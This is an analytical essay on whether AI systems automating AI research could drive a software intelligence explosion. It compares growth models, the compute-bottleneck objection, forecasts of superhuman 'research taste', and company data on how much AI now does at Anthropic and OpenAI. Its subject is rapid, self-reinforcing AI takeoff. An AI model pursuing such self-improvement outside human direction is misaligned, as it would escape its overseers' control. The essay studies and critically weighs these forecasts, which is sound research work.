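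Even if METR is right, a doubling doesn't show that the loop can sustain itself. A loop with half the strength needed to sustain itself also doubles the effect of outside growth in chips and staff. Each gain from outside leads to a second gain half its size, then another a quarter its size, and so on, for a total of twice the original gain. With such a loop, progress would slow down if the outside growth stopped.

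### Naam's estimate

Naam thinks the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, though in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* he calls his calibration tentative. He still expects AI to improve very quickly by the standards of other technologies.

Part of Naam's evidence is that laboratories get little from using more AI. He reports that at OpenAI, token use per researcher rose 124-fold, while the number of experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. If that relationship were stable, doubling token use would produce about 7% more experiments, and doubling the number of experiments would take around 1,000 times as many tokens. This is a harsh test of AI's usefulness, because the number of experiments also depends on available compute, and researchers use AI for other work too.

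Naam also doubts that large numbers of agents can keep the loop going. In the experiments he reviews, each doubling of a team of agents adds at most a fixed amount, not the fixed percentage that the usual growth models assume. Returns like that can't sustain a loop in which every doubling of efficiency takes a fixed percentage more research than the last.

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas are sceptical too. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* reports, based on their model, that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. That makes an explosion less likely but doesn't rule one out, since Tadepalli's model also assumes this and still allows one.

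### Why the answers differ

Tadepalli's efficiency returns of 1.07 and Cunningham and colleagues' returns to research of 1 are practically the same, given how uncertain both are. The larger disagreement is about how much AI adds to research. Tadepalli asks whether past rates of improvement would be enough for lasting acceleration once AI was doing nearly all the work, and he uses no data on how much AI helps researchers now. Cunningham and colleagues ask how strong the loop is today.

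Both could be right, since extra AI labour helps much more once humans do only a few of the research tasks. A loop at half the necessary strength in 2026 could therefore become strong enough later if AI kept taking over tasks and becoming more efficient.

In Tadepalli's model, rapid progress in capability can't make up for slow progress in efficiency in the long run. It can in Cunningham and colleagues' model, which adds the loops together. Their basic calibration leaves out any gain in efficiency, so it mainly tests whether smarter models alone are enough. But Anthropic's engineers presumably also used Claude much more heavily than they had in early 2025, so some of the 9% per point may be due to more AI labour. The data can't separate that from the effect of smarter models.

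Much of the difference between Cunningham and colleagues and Naam could come from how much they think AI helps now. If AI has made researchers only 1.4 times as productive, Cunningham and colleagues' formula gives a shortfall of about a factor of seven, the same as Naam's figure, though he may have reached it another way. With the fourfold gain that Anthropic's engineers reported, the shortfall is less than a factor of two.

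## If experiments are scarce, does a better researcher help more than extra ones?

A better researcher probably helps more, because extra researchers have to share the same experiments, while a better one can get more out of each experiment. Testing an idea usually means training a new model. According to Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days*, this is so expensive that researchers are constantly limited in how many experiments they can run.

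This scarcity is the basis of the *compute bottleneck* objection to a software intelligence explosion. With a fixed number of chips, better software might multiply the number of AI researchers a thousandfold, but it would not add any chips for testing their ideas. The extra researchers could make better use of the existing chips, for example by catching bugs before a run starts. After that, the number of experiments they could run would limit progress. And since ideas get harder to find, each improvement would take more experiments than the last. Tadepalli's model leaves out experiments, so we can't use it to answer this objection.

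### Thinking and testing

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put the objection into the standard growth equation by giving research two inputs:

dA/dt = δ·F^λ·A^(1−β)

F = [γ·K^((ε−1)/ε) + (1−γ)·L^((ε−1)/ε)]^(ε/(ε−1))

*F* is research effort, *K* is experiment compute and *L* is all research labour, human and AI. *A* is the efficiency of AI, as in the equations for a labour explosion. The constant γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, is the weight of compute in research. The *elasticity of substitution*, ε (epsilon), measures how easily labour and experiment compute can replace each other. If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour, a laboratory that wants to keep its costs down will use ε% more compute per researcher.

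This elasticity works mathematically like σ, the substitutability between research tasks, but it measures how well extra thinking can make up for too few experiments. If AI could do every research task, σ would no longer matter, but a shortage of chips for experiments could still hold research back.

When ε is below 1, research effort has a ceiling that no amount of labour can raise. When it is 1 or more, there is no ceiling. Suppose AI can do all the research and *L* therefore grows with *A*. The condition for an explosion on fixed hardware is then:

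| Elasticity between labour and experiment compute | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | λ > β |
| Exactly 1 | (1−γ)·λ > β |
| Below 1 | β < 0 |

If the elasticity is above 1, the condition is the same as for a labour explosion. At exactly 1, labour counts only in proportion to its weight, so if labour and compute have equal weights, λ must be more than twice β. Below 1, an explosion would require ideas to get easier to find as the field advances. A fixed human staff could then produce an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

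They add that an explosion in *A* would make the AIs smarter without limit only if intelligence kept rising with effective training compute.

### What four laboratories bought

Whitfill and Wu estimated ε from the compute and staff of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over that period, and the laboratories bought so much more of it that its share of their budgets rose. That share should have fallen if compute and researchers were hard to substitute for each other. Counting all research compute, Whitfill and Wu estimate ε at 2.58, which means a shortage of compute would not stop an explosion.

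They then replaced *K* with the number of experiments a laboratory could run at close to the scale of its largest models. Experiments at that scale became more expensive, because the models grew faster than computing prices fell. If staff and experiments were good substitutes, laboratories would have responded by relying on more staff and fewer experiments, but they did not. This version gives an elasticity of −0.10. The theory does not allow a negative value, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers would add nothing unless the laboratory could also run more large experiments. More efficient algorithms wouldn't help either, because they would increase the effective compute for experiments and for the largest model by the same proportion, leaving the number of large experiments unchanged.

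Each estimate is more than two standard errors from 1, even after allowing for errors in the data, so the answer depends mostly on which experiments count. Adding the size of the largest models to the analysis changed the result, which Whitfill and Wu say should not have happened if the first version were right. But the data for the second version are worse.

The data behind both estimates are weak. There are only 27 observations, one for each laboratory in each year. Nobody outside the laboratories knows how much compute they used for research, so Whitfill and Wu took a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, then applied that ratio to every laboratory and every year. As a result, the number of large experiments never changes in their data, although it is one of the two inputs they are trying to study. They acknowledge that this could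 make the second estimate badly wrong. Some of the wage figures come from job advertisements and salary websites.

The study also treats all researchers as interchangeable, so even a perfect estimate of this kind would only show what happens when a laboratory hires more people of the same quality.

### How much can extra labour speed things up?

Tom Davidson answers the objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He first calculates how fast software could improve if a laboratory had unlimited labour but no more chips than today. The last column of the table gives those limits, and the other columns give the results of the same formula for smaller increases in labour. All figures are multiples of today's speed, assuming that labour and compute currently matter equally.

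| Elasticity | 1,000 times the labour | 100,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 32 | 316 | No limit |

Researchers at Epoch AI had based the objection on an estimate of 0.7 for US manufacturing. If that estimate applied to AI research, progress could never exceed about six times today's pace. Davidson reports that economists' estimates for other parts of the economy range from about 0.45 to 0.87.

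Davidson doubts that such estimates apply to AI research. They come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies by about a factor of two, whereas an intelligence explosion would raise the ratio of labour to compute by a factor of many thousands. They also tend to measure effects within a year or so. Over longer periods, firms can find new ways of working that use more of whatever has become abundant, and he thinks fast AI researchers could reorganise a laboratory in days or weeks.

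The limits also seem too low to him. After talking to AI researchers about what they would do with abundant labour, he finds a limit below ten times today's speed implausible and one below 30 times somewhat implausible. With that much labour, researchers could run smaller experiments, design them better, stop the unpromising ones early and optimise every part of the software. He concludes that the elasticity is most likely between 0.83 and 1. He says the choice of value within that range makes little difference until labour has grown by much more than a thousandfold. That seems slightly overstated, because with 1,000 times the labour, progress is already three times faster at an elasticity of 1 than at 0.83.

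Another of his replies is that experiments need less compute as AI becomes more efficient. If algorithms become twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. *K* then grows in proportion to *A*, just as *L* does. *F* therefore also grows in proportion to *A*, whatever the elasticity is, and the condition for an explosion is again λ > β.

This works only if experiments on models of a fixed ability remain useful. Someone who thinks only experiments near the frontier count can object that the number of those is still fixed. Davidson replies that the number of such experiments the world could run has fallen over the past ten years, because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI compute, yet algorithmic progress did not slow. That is good evidence against an elasticity near zero, but weaker evidence against one of 0.7,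 because the number of researchers grew a great deal in the same period and may have made up for some of the loss.

A laboratory might also avoid the bottleneck by doing different research. Davidson mentions better scaffolding, better training data and conclusions drawn from small experiments. Any one of these would be enough if it worked without large amounts of compute. He considers this his most important reply, but he doesn't estimate how much progress any of them could produce.

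He also objects that the economic estimates compare more workers with fewer, not smarter workers with less smart ones. This objection matters most for the choice between a better researcher and extra ones. However, his own limits apply to unlimited labour of any quality, "no matter how smart" the AI researchers are. If greater intelligence only adds to *L*, it runs into the same ceiling as extra copies. A smarter researcher can get past that ceiling only by contributing something the formula does not count as labour.

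Given all this, Davidson gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute would rise at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware. In their report, he and Eth effectively assumed an elasticity of 1, which he now thinks was probably a little too high.

### More progress per experiment

*Research taste* is the skill of choosing which experiments and research directions are worth pursuing. The term often also covers skill at interpreting the results. A researcher with better taste makes more progress from the same number of experiments.

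Suppose a laboratory has enough chips to run 100 experiments a month. It has 20 AI researchers who can each prepare five experiments a month, and one experiment in 20 leads to an improvement. The laboratory therefore makes five improvements a month.

If the laboratory doubles the number of researchers, they prepare 200 experiments, but the chips can still run only 100, so it still makes five improvements. If it instead keeps the original 20 researchers and doubles the share of experiments that succeed, from one in 20 to one in ten, it makes ten improvements on the same chips.

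The extra researchers in the first case could still help by checking the code and stopping failing experiments early. If this saved a fifth of the compute, the laboratory could run 125 experiments and make about six improvements a month. To match the researchers with better taste, the extra researchers would have to halve the compute per experiment.

With enough chips for 200 experiments, doubling either the staff or the success rate would produce ten improvements. So better taste helps whether or not experiments are scarce, while extra researchers help mainly when there are spare chips.

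A larger staff could also propose 200 experiments and run only the best 100, but this helps only if someone can tell which ones are best, as with repeated attempts at a problem.

### From superhuman coders to superhuman taste

AI 2027 is a scenario, published in April 2025, in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent within about a year. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) explain the estimates behind that part of the scenario in *Takeoff Forecast*. They divide AI research into implementing experiments (coding, running and monitoring them) and selecting experiments (including interpreting the results). They expect AI to master implementation first because code is easier to evaluate and there is more data to train on.

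The forecast goes through four milestones. The last column shows how much faster software improves than it would without AI's help.

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Speed of software progress |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Implement experiments as well as the best engineer | 5 times |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Do all AI research as well as the best human | 25 times |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Do AI research far better than the best human | 250 times |
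| Artificial superintelligence | Do every cognitive task far better than the best human | 2,000 times |

At the first three milestones, the company can run 30 AIs for each of its human researchers, and each AI finishes its tasks 30 times as fast as the best human would.

Superhuman coders make coding about 100 times faster but research only about five times faster, because they have to wait for experiments to finish and for people to decide what to try next. Much of the fivefold gain comes from using chips better. For example, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that the company could speed up research by 1.5 to 3 times by giving its most important project most of the chips for a while, since fast coders would not leave the chips idle between experiments.

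For the second milestone, they first imagine that every human researcher works 30 times as fast. Each hour of work then has a thirtieth of the compute, so they estimate that progress becomes only seven times faster. Having 30 times as many researchers makes it another three times faster, and making them all as good as the best researcher multiplies the speed by another 2.5. Copies of one AI may all have the same blind spots, which they guess roughly halves the total speedup, to a factor of about 26. On these figures, throughput speeds up research by a factor of 21 and better researchers by only 2.5, but the larger gain takes 900 times as much throughput.

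Beyond that milestone, the whole increase from 25 to 250 comes from greater ability, because the superintelligent AI researcher is no faster or more numerous than the superhuman one. Kokotajlo and Lifland based the increase on an informal survey of eight friends who worked, or had worked, at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Respondents estimated how much faster research would go if everyone at the company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. The median answer was 6.25 times, including a factor of 3.25 from choosing better experiments. The superintelligent researcher exceeds the best human by twice the gap between the best and median researchers, and two factors of 3.25 multiply to about ten.

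If taste never rose above the best human's, this method would give no way to get from 25 to 250. Kokotajlo and Lifland say that without better experiment selection, progress would soon hit sharply diminishing returns, because hardware is limited and experiments take time.

However, they think that more AI, as well as smarter AI, can supply taste. In another breakdown of the 25-fold figure, they estimated that the quantity of researchers would improve the choice of experiments by a factor of two to eight, and better researchers by a factor of 1.5 to five. They rejected the total from that breakdown, 417 times, as too high. Still, they apparently thought at that stage that having more researchers could improve the choice of experiments at least as much as having better ones.

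Kokotajlo and Lifland also argue that choosing better experiments can get around some of the bottlenecks in research. If AI can't speed up implementation at all but chooses experiments that are three times as valuable, research progresses three times as fast without any more experiments.

Their forecast implies returns to research, *r*, of about 4, compared with the 1.2 that Davidson and Houlden use. They attribute most of the difference to intuitions about how much new capabilities are worth. They argue for considering how much compute old methods would need to match today's best systems, as well as how little compute new methods need to match old ones. Old methods might never be good enough for some new abilities.

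### A singularity in research taste

In December 2025 the same group replaced its forecast with AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which tracks coding and research taste separately. Coding labour and experiment compute together determine how many experiments the company can run. The model calls this experiment throughput, which is narrower than the throughput of AI work in general. It then multiplies by taste:

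research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

The default settings make coding labour and experiment compute mild complements, with an elasticity of about 0.87, so on fixed hardware, extra coders can raise experiment throughput only up to a ceiling. Research taste has no such ceiling because it multiplies the value of each experiment instead of adding to labour. A smarter researcher can therefore increase progress beyond what any number of extra coders could achieve.

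Better taste can also feed back on itself. Suppose AI's taste doubles *m* times for each doubling of *A*, while experiment throughput stays the same. The growth rate of *A* is then proportional to

A^(m−β)

Growth accelerates if *m* is greater than β, meaning that taste improves faster than good ideas get harder to find. The condition for a labour explosion was λ > β, so *m* replaces the parallelisation penalty, λ. *On the Possibility of a Tastularity* gives this kind of explosion its informal name, "tastularity", and the AI Futures Project calls it a "taste-only singularity".

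In 38% of the project's simulations, each doubling of AI's effect on the speed of research takes less time than the one before. In the median case, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last, which corresponds to an *m* of about 0.8 times β. In 17% of the simulations, the doublings shorten at least as quickly as in AI 2027, where each took about 0.7 times as long as the last.

In the project's forecast, any software intelligence explosion comes mainly from better research taste. Its median case is therefore mild evidence against an explosion on fixed hardware. The full model also includes growing compute and further improvements in coding, so AI can still become superintelligent without a singularity driven by taste alone.

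All these results depend on how the model measures taste. The model assigns a value of 1 to the experiments a median researcher chooses and 3.7 to those chosen by a researcher at the 99.9th percentile. Each doubling of effective training compute raises an AI's taste by a fixed number of standard deviations, and each standard deviation multiplies the value of its experiments by the same factor. An AI three times as far above the median as the 99.9th-percentile researcher would therefore choose experiments worth 3.7³, or about 50, times as much as the median researcher's. The model also caps taste, which eventually slows this growth.

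Few direct tests of AI's research taste existed when the project built its model, so it estimated how fast taste would improve from how quickly AI had moved through the human range on other measures. This estimate is the main reason the new model predicts a slower takeoff than AI 2027. The forecast of research taste therefore relies largely on evidence about other skills, some of which may be much easier to train.

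### Forecasts without better taste

If research taste stays fixed in the AI Futures model, extra coding labour matters less and less as experiment compute becomes the bottleneck. The model's settings allow a wide range of answers about when that happens. Its 90% range for the speed-up from unlimited coding labour is 2x to about 200x.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) makes a forecast without modelling research taste. Thomas Kwa reduced the AI Futures model from 33 parameters to eight. He assumes that AI comes close to automating all AI research but never fully does, and that the people doing the remaining work are the bottleneck on labour. In his median forecast, AI can do 99% of research tasks in 2032. In most of his simulations, research output is 300 to 3,000 times higher by 2035.

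Most of that increase probably comes from hardware, which keeps growing in Kwa's model. If AI can do 99% of the tasks, people can put 100 times as much work into each remaining task. But labour accounts for only about 12% to 35% of the combined returns to labour and compute. With values from the middle of Kwa's ranges, a hundredfold increase in effective labour multiplies research output by about 2.6.

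Kwa's assumptions also rule out faster-than-exponential growth in software unless its inputs grow that fast too, so his model can't show whether better taste would cause an explosion, only that research could become hundreds of times more productive without one. He warns that if superhuman taste makes research much more efficient, the later stages could go faster than he predicts.

### Can AI learn taste without experiments?

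If AI can acquire taste only by running experiments, better taste can't get a laboratory around a shortage of experiments. *You can't skip exploration* treats research as learning from experience. It separates the amount of experience a researcher gathers from how much general insight each observation provides and how well the researcher explores. A researcher with good taste has presumably learned from many earlier results what tends to work.

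Suppose a laboratory has results from 10,000 past experiments and its hardware can run 1,000 more each month. If the AI's research taste doubles whenever the number of results doubles, the first doubling takes ten months, the second 20 and the third 40. Experiments become more valuable, but each doubling takes twice as long as the last, so better taste can't drive an explosion on its own.

In the AI Futures model, an AI's research taste depends on its effective training compute, regardless of how many experiments it has learned from. This assumption is reasonable if being a good researcher is mostly a matter of general intelligence, but too optimistic if taste consists mainly of experience with a particular kind of model. That experience would also go out of date as methods changed.

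AI has some ways around the problem. It could study the results of every team in the company, including unpublished failures, whereas a human researcher knows only a small part of that record well. This would probably give a large one-time gain. More efficient algorithms could also reduce the compute that small experiments need, so the record would grow faster. And a smarter AI might learn more from each result, just as some people need fewer examples than others.

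*On the Possibility of a Tastularity* goes further and suggests that a researcher with enough taste would need no new experiments, because they could work out the next design from existing results. This may be true for some improvements, such as a method that several old experiments pointed to but nobody noticed. It is less plausible when a method behaves differently in models larger than any yet trained, because the old results may contain no sign of the difference. The laboratory would then need at least a few large experiments, however good its researchers were.

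### How much better than the best human?

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that an AI at the limits of intelligence could be at least 1,000 times better at research than the top humans just by having better taste in which experiments to run. They see no sign that the benefits of better taste shrink near the top of the human range. They argue that if there were a thousand or a million Earths, at least one researcher would probably have about ten times better taste than anyone alive today, and that human minds are only a small part of the range of possible minds. They call this reasoning highly speculative.

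Large differences between people show that taste matters, but they are little evidence of how much better it could get. In the laboratory example, one experiment in 20 succeeds. If that is the median researcher's success rate and the best researcher does 3.25 times as well, about 16% of the best researcher's experiments succeed. An AI that never chose a failing experiment would succeed only about six times as often as the best researcher.

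To be 1,000 times better, the AI would also have to find much bigger improvements. That is possible, since some successful experiments are much more valuable than others. The training method Muon, for example, saved far more time than the AI contributions to the same competition. But nobody knows how many large improvements remain, or how many of them anyone could recognise as promising before testing.

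How much human researchers differ is also uncertain. Eight people's guesses about their colleagues are weak evidence, and a reputation for taste may partly reflect luck or access to more chips. Second Thoughts notes that choosing experiments is still very hit-and-miss, even for people known for doing it well. If an experiment's outcome often depends on details no one could know in advance, even a superhuman researcher will choose many experiments that fail.

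A low ceiling would make a taste-only singularity short-lived, but better taste would still matter. An AI six times better than the best human at choosing experiments would make research six times as productive on the same chips. If the elasticity were 0.71, that gain would be slightly more than a laboratory could get from an unlimited number of extra researchers.

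## Do current measurements show smarter AI or more of it?

Current measurements show both, but nobody can yet tell from them how much each contributes to AI research. AI systems do far more of the work at AI companies than they did a year ago, and they have become much better at research tasks with a clear goal and a quick test. There is only weak evidence that they have become better at deciding what to research.

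Most of the figures come from companies describing their own work. The table draws on Anthropic and on OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). The figures for the number of agents and the work that Claude "leads" come from Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*.

| Company | Measurement | Change | What it mainly measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Share of merged code that Claude wrote | From a few per cent in early 2025 to over 80% in May 2026 | A mixture |
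| Anthropic | Code merged per engineer per day | 8 times the 2024 level by mid-2026 | Throughput |
| Anthropic | Agents working at any one time | About 30,000 in August 2026 | Number of copies |
| Anthropic | Share of AI research and development that Claude "leads" | From under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August | Capability, mixed with adoption |
| Anthropic | Speed-up of a small training program | From about 3 times in May 2025 to 52 times in April 2026 | Capability |
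| Anthropic | How often Claude's next step beats a researcher's weak one | From 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026 | Capability |
| OpenAI | Agent workdays per human workday | From below 1 before June 2026 to 3.1 in mid-August | Throughput |
| OpenAI | "Automated research intern" | Goal reached by September 2026 | Capability |

None of these figures measures efficiency, because none gives the compute an agent needs to finish a task to a given quality. OpenAI does report that by mid-August its median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay. But spending per researcher could rise because agents had become better value or because they wasted more compute.

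### Code and agents

Claude's share of merged code doesn't show how much extra work gets done. If the typical engineer merges eight times as much code as in 2024 and Claude writes 80% of it, the other 20% is still 1.6 times what an engineer merged in 2024. So Claude's code may have mostly added to what people already wrote, rather than replacing it. The comparison is rough, because the other 20% includes automatically generated files. Anthropic also says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it ignores the quality of the code.

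The timing suggests that new abilities made the extra output possible. Code per engineer stayed flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude started to run code instead of only suggesting it, and rose faster in 2026, when models could work alone for longer. But engineers were also using Claude much more by then, so the timing can't show how much of the rise came from better models.

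Some of the new output is work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. But Anthropic had not thought the fixes worth four years of an engineer's time, so counting them as four years of research labour would overstate their value. In an August 2025 survey, Anthropic's staff reported a 50% productivity gain. They mostly described the gain as more output, and reported spending only slightly less time on each kind of task.

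The number of agents is even harder to interpret, since it leaves out how fast they work and how often they succeed. OpenAI's ratio of 3.1 is a little more useful because it counts working time. But as eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, it measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

A later Anthropic study suggests that the need for human input limits these agents. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that by August 2026, the agents employees direct were working six times as many hours as the employees themselves. But the agents spent about 80% of their session time waiting for human input.

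Suppose a session takes ten hours, with the agent working for two and waiting for eight. Doubling the agent's speed would save one hour, while halving the human input it needs would save four. Running more agents would add to the queue for the same people's attention. Some of the waiting is probably just employees leaving sessions open, so the advantage of a more independent agent may be smaller. Still, setting up, directing and supervising AI grew from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026, which also suggests that human attention is getting scarcer.

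### The work that Claude leads

Tadepalli defines capability as the share of research tasks that AI can do, and Anthropic's index comes closest to measuring this. The index covers 378 kinds of task, weighted by staff time. Anthropic's own models use internal records, such as Slack messages, to rate how far AI has automated each one, from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude "leads" a task if it can complete most of the work from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

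The rise to 26% could partly reflect adoption. If researchers began to delegate a task that Claude could already do in February, the index would go up without any gain in capability. Weighting by staff time is also a problem, because a decision that takes a few hours gets little weight even though it can determine how the company uses its chips for months.

How much automation the index shows also depends on what counts as automation. Mint reports that Claude leads or collaborates on more than 90% of the work but is not fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured. In Tadepalli's model, with σ at 0.5 and unlimited AI labour, automating none of the tasks leaves research output unchanged, automating 26% raises it at most 1.8-fold, and automating 90% raises it up to 100-fold. A forecaster who treats collaboration as automation would therefore greatly overestimate the gain from extra copies.

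The index also provides a rough check on Tadepalli's estimate of how fast the human-only share is shrinking. If all work below the "leads" level counts as human-only, that share fell from about 99% to 74% in six months, a continuous rate of about 0.6 a year. His estimate from time horizons is about 2.5 before he removes the contribution of hardware. If software accounts for 46% of the 0.6, as he assumes for horizons, the rate due to software is 0.27, slightly below the 0.34 that his capability condition requires. Six months is too short to establish a trend, and automation could speed up after a slow start, but the comparison makes his large margin for capability look less secure.

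### Tests of a single system

The strongest evidence that models have become smarter comes from giving successive models the same task. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it asks the model to make a small training program run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times faster, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times faster.

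The 52-fold speedup depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, so it doesn't mean that real training runs became 52 times faster. The published result also omits how much compute each model used. It is easy to check whether code runs faster, so many attempts by Opus 4 might have closed part of the gap, but nobody has published that comparison.

An Anthropic experiment on AI safety research mixes the two kinds of gain more obviously. It tested how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best achievable result. A team of Claude agents closed 97%, using about $18,000 of compute. But the agents worked for 800 hours in total, perhaps ten times as long as the two people, so the result could be due to better ideas or to many more trials.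 People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

Anthropic has one test aimed directly at research judgement. The company collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether Claude's suggestion was better than the researcher's. It preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion 64% of the time. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, it preferred the models' suggestions about 20% of the time.

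The rise from 51% to 64% is some evidence that research taste is improving, because each model made only one suggestion, so the gain didn't come from running more copies. It isn't evidence that Claude has better taste than the researchers. If the two kinds of moment were equally common, and the 20% applied to Mythos Preview, Claude would win about 42% of the time. Suggesting the next step in a session is also much easier than choosing a research direction for the next year.

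OpenAI uses "research intern" to mean AI that people can give clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher days. That is a claim about capability, but the agents still needed help. Over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the *successful* tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. OpenAI doesn't break these interventions down by purpose. If people were mostly supplying missing passwords, a small change to the set-up would remove the need for their help, but OpenAI would need a better model if they were mostly correcting the agents' bad ideas.

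High-level planning makes up very little of the text that OpenAI's agents produce. That fits the view that researchers make the high-level decisions themselves, but a plan is also much shorter than the code that implements it.

Tests of capability can also become too easy. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of Anthropic's autonomy tests. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to judge whether the model could replace entry-level researchers. As a result, the measurements may be least precise when a model is close to doing a whole job.

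### More output, but how much more progress?

Studies outside the AI companies let us compare the amount of work with its results. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company whose management wanted AI to double their output within a year. The monthly number of pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for review) per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

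Part of this increase would probably have happened anyway. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of coworkers in the same months, and their preferred estimate is a 1.46-fold gain. Developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so even that gain may not be entirely due to AI.

The company's spending on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, rose about 20-fold per developer between July 2025 and April 2026, while pull requests rose 1.7-fold. If that relationship held in general, doubling the spending would produce about 13% more pull requests. But Claude Code was new to the company in July 2025 and many developers were still using another tool, so the true return on extra AI work was probably higher.

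This company had better data than most on who used AI and when, and Anthropic released three new models during the study, but the researchers still could not separate the effect of better models from that of heavier use. An invented release date, in a month with no new model, appeared to raise output as much as the real ones did. The gain grew as developers used AI more, which could mean that they were learning to use it well, giving it more work or benefiting from better models.

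The extra code also needed reviewers. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. Automated reviews rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not go up, so there is no sign that quality collapsed, but this is a crude test because it would miss code that works but is hard to maintain.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found a larger gap between activity and finished products. AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but software releases by only 30%. These figures would be consistent if coding made up about 36% of the work behind a release and nothing else got faster. A company that measured only its coding activity would then overstate how much its releases had increased.

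How fast models improve is the most important result for AI research. Anthropic had earlier found no sustained twofold acceleration that it could attribute to AI. METR's more recent study, described in Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, estimated that progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as before. Progress on Anthropic's own index of tests had become 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall range, which allows for other uncertainties, was 1.3 to 3.

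The study doesn't clearly contradict Anthropic's earlier finding. If AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, AI alone would have sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. That is less than double, and far less than the twelvefold gain in working speed that some employees reported in informal polls.

METR did not think growth in computing power explained the acceleration, but readers have to trust METR on much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most useful. The index may also exaggerate the models' overall improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check.

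According to Diario Popular, Anthropic's researchers mainly used AI as an assistant, and progress did not yet depend on AI working fully autonomously. If METR is right, smarter models are arriving faster, but the faster pace could come from better assistants or from more assistants per researcher.

### Two research questions

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could do a whole research project. It used the central questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers. One paper was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting changes in the data fed to a model that works with tables. Researchers who wrote the original papers graded the results.

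Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of credits for running AI models, separate credits for experiments and full web access. It could start other agents and send its drafts to AI reviewers. The researchers fixed a software fault, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing, but gave no advice on the research questions.

The agents did all the engineering themselves. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments. Their first ideas resembled the original authors'. Both papers were nonetheless clear rejections, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

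The agents gave up on good ideas too soon. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. The other tried several ways to detect changes in the data, failed on small tests, and then argued that no such method existed. The AI reviewers found many of the weaknesses that the human experts later criticised, but the agents responded mostly by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, and neither started again with a different approach.

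Both agents also left more than half of their $3,000 unspent. If a shortage of throughput had been holding them back, they would have run out of money while they still had useful work to do. They could have paid for about twice as much AI work, so halving its price would not have removed any limit they had reached. They lacked the judgement to see that the papers were not good enough and that a different approach was worth trying.

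The agents seemed to have little sense of how much they could do in an hour, which could instead explain the unspent money. Developers might fix this with training or with software that tells an agent to continue. Kirgis and colleagues tried something similar when they repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, using software that restarted the agent whenever it stopped early. The agent spent the full $3,000 in just over two days and produced a paper with many of the same faults.

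This second result suggests more strongly than the unspent budgets did that spending more would not have been enough. But its implications for throughput are less clear, because this agent did run short of money. It spent most of its budget trying out ideas and had little left to test the best one properly. Cheaper AI might have helped, and so might a better decision about when to stop exploring.

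The agents used much of their budgets badly, but the extra inference compute they used to think more at each step seemed to improve their work. In trial runs with Opus 4.8's extended reasoning switched off, the agents wrote worse papers and only skimmed the literature.

Two projects are too few to estimate a success rate. If agents had a 30% chance of producing an acceptable paper on each project, they would fail twice in a row 49% of the time. At the usual 95% confidence level, two failures rule out only success rates above about 78%. The low scores and the similar mistakes add some information, but not enough for an estimate.

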